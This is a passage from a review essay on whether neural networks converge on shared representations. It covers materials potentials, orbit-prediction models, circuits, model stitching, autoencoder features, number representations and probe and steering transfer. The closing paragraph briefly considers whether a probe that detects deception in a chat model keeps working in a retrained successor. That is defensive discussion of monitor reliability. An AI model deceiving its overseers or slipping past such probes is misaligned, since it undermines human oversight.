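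PBE has known errors, such as slightly overestimating the size of most crystals. Networks trained on PBE data will tend to reproduce this error, so agreement among them can't reveal it.

Chorna and colleagues measured how much the functional matters by comparing two MACE potentials whose training data differed only in the functional, PBE for one and the newer r2SCAN for the other. The reconstruction errors between them were comparable to those between other MACE potentials with different training data, where a linear formula misses about 10 percent of the variation. The choice of functional therefore clearly affects the representation, though less than a different design or a different target property does.

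A realist can point out that both functionals approximate the same exact energy, and that physicists check them against experiments. Similarities between the two potentials are then less likely to be artefacts of either approximation. But the potentials also share a design, a set of structures, the framework of density functional theory and the choice of energy as the quantity to predict. Researchers could vary these too by training a network directly on laboratory measurements, such as melting points or X-ray patterns, and comparing it with the potentials.

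The evidence for convergence is strongest within materials science, where more accurate models have more similar representations, at least on familiar materials and when the representations are averaged over whole structures. Models of small molecules have similar representations across two ways of describing the same molecules. Neither result shows that models of one domain converge with models of another, and the collapse on unfamiliar molecules is evidence that current models do not.

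Wider tests are difficult in practice because every similarity measure in this debate requires pairs of inputs that describe the same thing. A molecule can be represented by both a string and a set of coordinates, but no material in OMat24 corresponds to a particular economy or ecosystem. Researchers can therefore test convergence only across sciences that study the same objects. Pluralists who emphasize differences of scale, such as those between ray and wave optics, are often concerned with sciences that study different objects.

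### Orbits without forces

Researchers can also compare a network with the theory scientists use for the same subject, rather than with another network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on planetary orbits and tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. They gave the trained network a small amount of information about a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A network that had organized its knowledge of orbits around forces should extrapolate as Newton's law predicts.

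The network predicted orbits very accurately but did not extrapolate in this way. The formula that Vafa and colleagues found to describe its force predictions made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces did not emerge even with 20 billion word-like units of training data, and seeks an explanation in the network's built-in biases.

Predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces involved. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Someone who knows the shape of a planet's orbit and how long the planet takes to complete it can predict where the planet will be without knowing how strongly the sun pulls on it. Potentials are different because chemists decided in advance that forces were worth representing and included them in the training data.

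In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that such mismatches are common. In his view, deep networks often track real regularities, but their representations don't correspond to the subject's natural variables, and their competence consists of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles.

The orbit experiment counts against the idea that accurate prediction leads a network to the same concepts as physicists. It is less decisive about whether networks converge with one another. Several networks trained on orbits might all describe them as ellipses, and so converge without learning Newton's law, or each might rely on its own shortcuts. Finding out would require training many such networks and comparing them with one another as well as with Newton's law.

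## Do single features and their functions recur across networks?

Networks that arrange their representations of planetary orbits similarly could still compute their predictions differently. Such differences matter most in interpretability, the study of how a network produces its outputs. Researchers may spend months working out one part of one model, and they want to know whether other models have it too.

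Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock, often place the numbers around a circle. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks can use this circle in two different ways. Some add the angles of the two numbers, much as one turns a clock hand. Others use the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. For example, 9 + 5 and 12 + 2 both give 2. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1, on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre.

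### The universality hypothesis

In a 2020 essay on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Features are directions in a layer's activations that respond to some recognizable property, and circuits are groups of features connected by the network's weights. A circuit might detect cars by combining features for windows and wheels. The researchers found features for curves in several well-known classifiers but acknowledged that their evidence was limited.

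Earlier evidence was mixed. In 2015 Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained several image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on the same images, then matched neurons between pairs of networks by how strongly their activations correlated. Some neurons had a close counterpart in every network and others had none. Groups of neurons sometimes covered the same range of patterns even though the individual neurons didn't match.

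Later searches covered more varied networks. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* describes work from 2023 in which Amil Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", units that respond to the same things, such as wheels or animal faces, in vision models with different designs and training. A search for the best matches can show that some common units exist, but not what share of a network they make up.

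Circuits have received less attention. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on clock arithmetic and related operations. They found the same general method in every network, but networks from different training runs used different components, such as different sets of circles in clock arithmetic. A researcher who understood one network would know what kind of circuit to look for in the next, but would still have to find out which version it contained.

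### Plugging one network into another

Model stitching tests whether the later layers of one network can work with the representation of another. Bansal and colleagues used it in 2021 to compare image classifiers:

1. Train networks A and B separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Keep A's layers up to a chosen point and B's layers after the corresponding point.
3. Insert a simple layer between them, such as a linear map, to translate A's activations into B's coordinates.
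4. Train only this new layer, on the original task.
5. Compare the accuracy of the combined network with that of the original networks.

Accuracy fell only slightly when A and B had started from different random weights, even when one had learned from labelled images and the other by self-supervision. Bansal and colleagues also found that early layers trained on more data could improve a network trained on less data.

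Successful stitching shows that B's later layers can use information in A's activations after a simple translation, which a similarity score can't show. But the two networks may still rely on different features. Suppose A tells bananas from limes by shape, with an activation of +1 for long fruit and −1 for round fruit, while B uses colour, with +1 for yellow and −1 for green. If every banana in the images is yellow and every lime is green, B's later layers can classify every image correctly from A's signal. But the stitched network would label a green banana "banana", while B alone would label it "lime".

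Training the middle layer on the task makes this problem worse, because the layer will use any signal that improves accuracy. A failure is also hard to interpret, since A may contain the right information in a form that a linear map can't translate.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so most current work compares features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, often tens of thousands. Its decoder learns the directions, and its encoder learns which ones to use for each vector.

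If a network had one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

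Autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, had about 32,000 features each and shared only 42 percent of them. Those for the much larger Llama 3 8B had 131,000 features each and shared 30 percent. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another autoencoder responded to something else.

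The amount of overlap depends on the method. It was higher for smaller autoencoders, longer training and an older type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90 percent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

The missing features may matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording, but together they lie in subspaces that recur between training runs. Similarly, two people can describe every position on the same map using different pairs of directions, one using north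 and east and the other using northeast and southeast.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B using different amounts of text, and compared them with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million word fragments. With 5 million fragments, reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2 percent of the features matched. With 50 million, 29 percent matched.

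These results complicate comparisons between different language models. If only 30 percent of features match between two autoencoders for the same model, a 20 percent match between two models is little evidence of how much the models themselves differ. Comparing whole sets of features avoids part of this problem. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did this for several language models and, according to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, found that the models' features covered similar spaces.

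Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, would not expect there to be one correct way to divide up a network. Citing Mitchell's pluralism, they argue that researchers should judge each way by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network's behaviour. They also point out that "feature" can mean either a direction inside the network or the property it stands for. Two networks could both represent positive sentiment, one with a single direction and the other with several. Matching directions one to one would miss what they share, but deciding what each network represents raises the disjunction problem.

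### The same pattern in number representations

Numbers are a good test case because researchers know what structure to look for. Language models tend to represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found these periods in every language model they examined, in older word vectors and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text.

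A repeating pattern doesn't guarantee that a model separates odd numbers from even ones. Suppose two models each place eight numbers on a line:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in model A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Position in model B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

In both models the odd numbers lie 1 unit higher than the even numbers on average, so the pattern with period 2 is equally strong. A cutoff at 0.5 separates odd from even perfectly in model A, but the best single cutoff in model B classifies only five of the eight numbers correctly. Fu and colleagues prove in general that the repeating pattern is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of separation.

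Fu and colleagues found the same contrast in models of about 300 million parameters trained on identical text. For each model, they trained a linear classifier to recover a number's last digit from the model's vector for that number, and scored it on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect accuracy). A transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, scored 78. An LSTM, an older design, stayed at chance, although its repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's. The LSTM learned to separate the digits once the researchers added residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer.

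Changing the training text also affected the transformer:

| Change to the text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most one number in each passage | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between passages | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

The repeating pattern persisted through all these changes. A researcher who looked only for the pattern would conclude that all the models had learned the same thing, even though some had learned little more than how common each number is.

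Experiments on addition show the influence of human conventions more clearly. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of long numbers, which the models received in chunks of up to three digits. Training runs with different optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights) arrived at the same periods. To produce a correct chunk of the answer, a model has to add two chunks and carry anything over 999, much as in clock arithmetic. When the numbers fit in one chunk, this requirement no longer applied and the representation varied between runs. For long sums written in base 15, the models separated numbers by periods of 3, 5 and 15.

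Pluralists can explain this easily because the periods come from how people write numbers and how developers split them into tokens. A defender of convergence can reply that the agreement is robust under similar conditions. Existing language models ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters all separated numbers almost perfectly by periods 2, 5 and 10.

### Translating embeddings without examples

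Researchers can also translate whole vectors from one model to another without identifying any features. Rishi Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 for text-embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector for uses such as search. They had vectors from two models but no passage for which they knew both vectors.

Their translator therefore had to rely on the overall shape of each collection. They trained it so that another network could not distinguish its output from genuine vectors of the second model, translating a vector there and back returned the original, and relations between passages stayed the same. For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. This is strong evidence that those models share a good deal of geometry, but they were all trained on human text for similar uses.

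Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tried to connect models without paired data by matching the overall distributions of their vectors or features. On real embeddings, this didn't reliably match individual inputs until about 1 percent of the data came in known pairs. Their method differs from that of Jha and colleagues, so the results don't contradict each other, but unpaired translation evidently doesn't work with every method.

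Dhimoila and colleagues also found that good translation between models doesn't guarantee matching features, or vice versa. One would expect this if two models represent the same map with different directions, because a translator can convert every position correctly even if no single direction in one model has a counterpart in the other.

### How a measure selects a mechanism

Even for whole representations, a claim that two networks work alike depends on which differences count. Grujičić makes this argument about comparisons between image classifiers and the brain in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. Researchers often measure how different two activation patterns are by either correlation, which ignores the overall strength of a response, or Euclidean distance, which doesn't.

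Suppose three neurons respond to three images:

| Image | Activations |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 |
| Q | 2, 4, 6 |
| R | 3, 2, 1 |

P and Q are identical by correlation, while P and R are as different as possible. By Euclidean distance, however, P is closer to R (2.8 units) than to Q (3.7 units). P and R are equivalent to later layers that respond to total activation, which is 6 for both, while P and Q are equivalent to later layers that respond to which neuron is most active. We can't tell from either measure which of these the network uses.

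Grujičić gives a real example from a study of a brain area that responds to faces. Fernando Ramírez and colleagues compared the hypothesis that each neuron there prefers a single viewing angle with the hypothesis that it responds alike to mirror-image views, such as a face turned 45 degrees left or right. Correlation favoured the first hypothesis, while Euclidean distance couldn't distinguish them. Grujičić concludes that a match under one measure doesn't establish a shared mechanism unless there is reason to think the measure captures what matters for recognizing objects.

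An experiment on the network can provide such a reason. In the example with three neurons, one could double all the activations for image P, which turns its pattern into Q's, and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, overall strength doesn't affect the output, at least for that image, and correlation is the better choice.

### Changing activations to test function

To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers can remove a direction, strengthen it, or replace its value with the value from another input. If the output changes as expected, the direction has some causal role, which correlation alone can't show.

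An intervention also needs a control, because a large enough disturbance will change almost any output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compared directions that disturbed a model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In one experiment, they pushed three language models towards answering "I don't know". On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points.

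Their main finding is that the best direction for detecting a concept usually isn't the best one for changing it. A probe detects a concept by measuring how far an activation vector points in some direction, while steering adds a direction to the vector. Suppose one activation rises with both the positivity and the length of a review, and a second rises only with its length. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the effect of length. But if this direction were added to the activations, later layers would process the review as if it were both more positive and shorter. For steering, it is better to change only the first activation.

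In real models, the simplest steering direction is the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts, such as true and false answers. When the two had equal side effects, steering with the best probe for truthfulness changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering with this average difference.

Sadeghi and Becker then carried both kinds of direction between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, three language models from different companies. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on 12,800 neutral texts, without telling the maps anything about truthfulness or sentiment. For the twelve combinations of concept, source model and target model:

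| | Share of the target model's own result |
|---|---|
| Transferred probes (performance above chance) | 81 to 91 percent |
| Transferred steering directions (effect) | 44 to 93 percent |

Steering lost more than probing in eleven of the twelve cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, so this is only a tendency in three models. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral texts. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also reports that translated steering directions kept much of their effect but appeared to be no more effective than directions computed in the target model.

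### Steering across a change of training

Models trained on different kinds of data provide a harder test. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed the direction of change at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce each word. They then fitted a single rotation between the word directions of two models and tested it on words left out of the fit.

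Between language models from different families, the rotation carried over much of a direction's effect, including its side effects on other words. For instance, steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". In the middle layers, the pattern of side effects from the rotated direction had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the pattern from the receiving model's own direction. The similarity between the models' word directions grew with size only up to about a billion parameters, so these results are better evidence of similarity than of continuing convergence.

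The rotation also worked between a language model and Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. Murphy and Brostow gave Qwen3-VL a picture with a dog in each half and added a direction translated from the language model, such as "elephant" minus "dog", to one half. In 92 percent of tests, Qwen3-VL named the new object for that half only, compared with 100 percent when the direction was its own. But Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which could account for the match.

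They therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. In all 437 pairings of a language model with a classifier, each model influenced the other in the intended direction, which shared text can't explain. But the translated directions had only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, and about two-thirds of that effect also raised related categories. The classifiers had also learned categories that people chose and named, so the two kinds of model were still connected through human practice.

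The result changed when the image models had learned without labels. The activations of DINOv2 and DINOv3 resemble those of language models, but their word directions matched no better than those of networks with randomized layers. Murphy and Brostow had to attach a classifier to these models after training, so the method may suit them poorly. Still, steering did not transfer in these models even though their activations were similar to those of language models.

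A probe for a broad concept such as sentiment will probably work in another language model trained on similar human text, after a linear map between their representations is applied. A transferred steering direction is a good starting point, but it needs testing in the new model. A single autoencoder feature may have no counterpart even in a second autoencoder for the same model. An account of a circuit in one model mainly suggests what to look for in another.

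Even these expectations can fail when a model has a new objective, tokenizer or design, as the results for DINO, addition and the LSTM suggest. This matters for safety monitoring too. If developers train a probe to detect deception in one chat model and then train the model's successor with much more reinforcement learning, the probe might still work. The successful transfers between Llama, Qwen and Gemma don't establish this, because they involved other concepts and didn't isolate a change of training. The developers would have to test the probe on known cases of deception in the new model. They would also need interventions to find out whether the direction affects what the model does.
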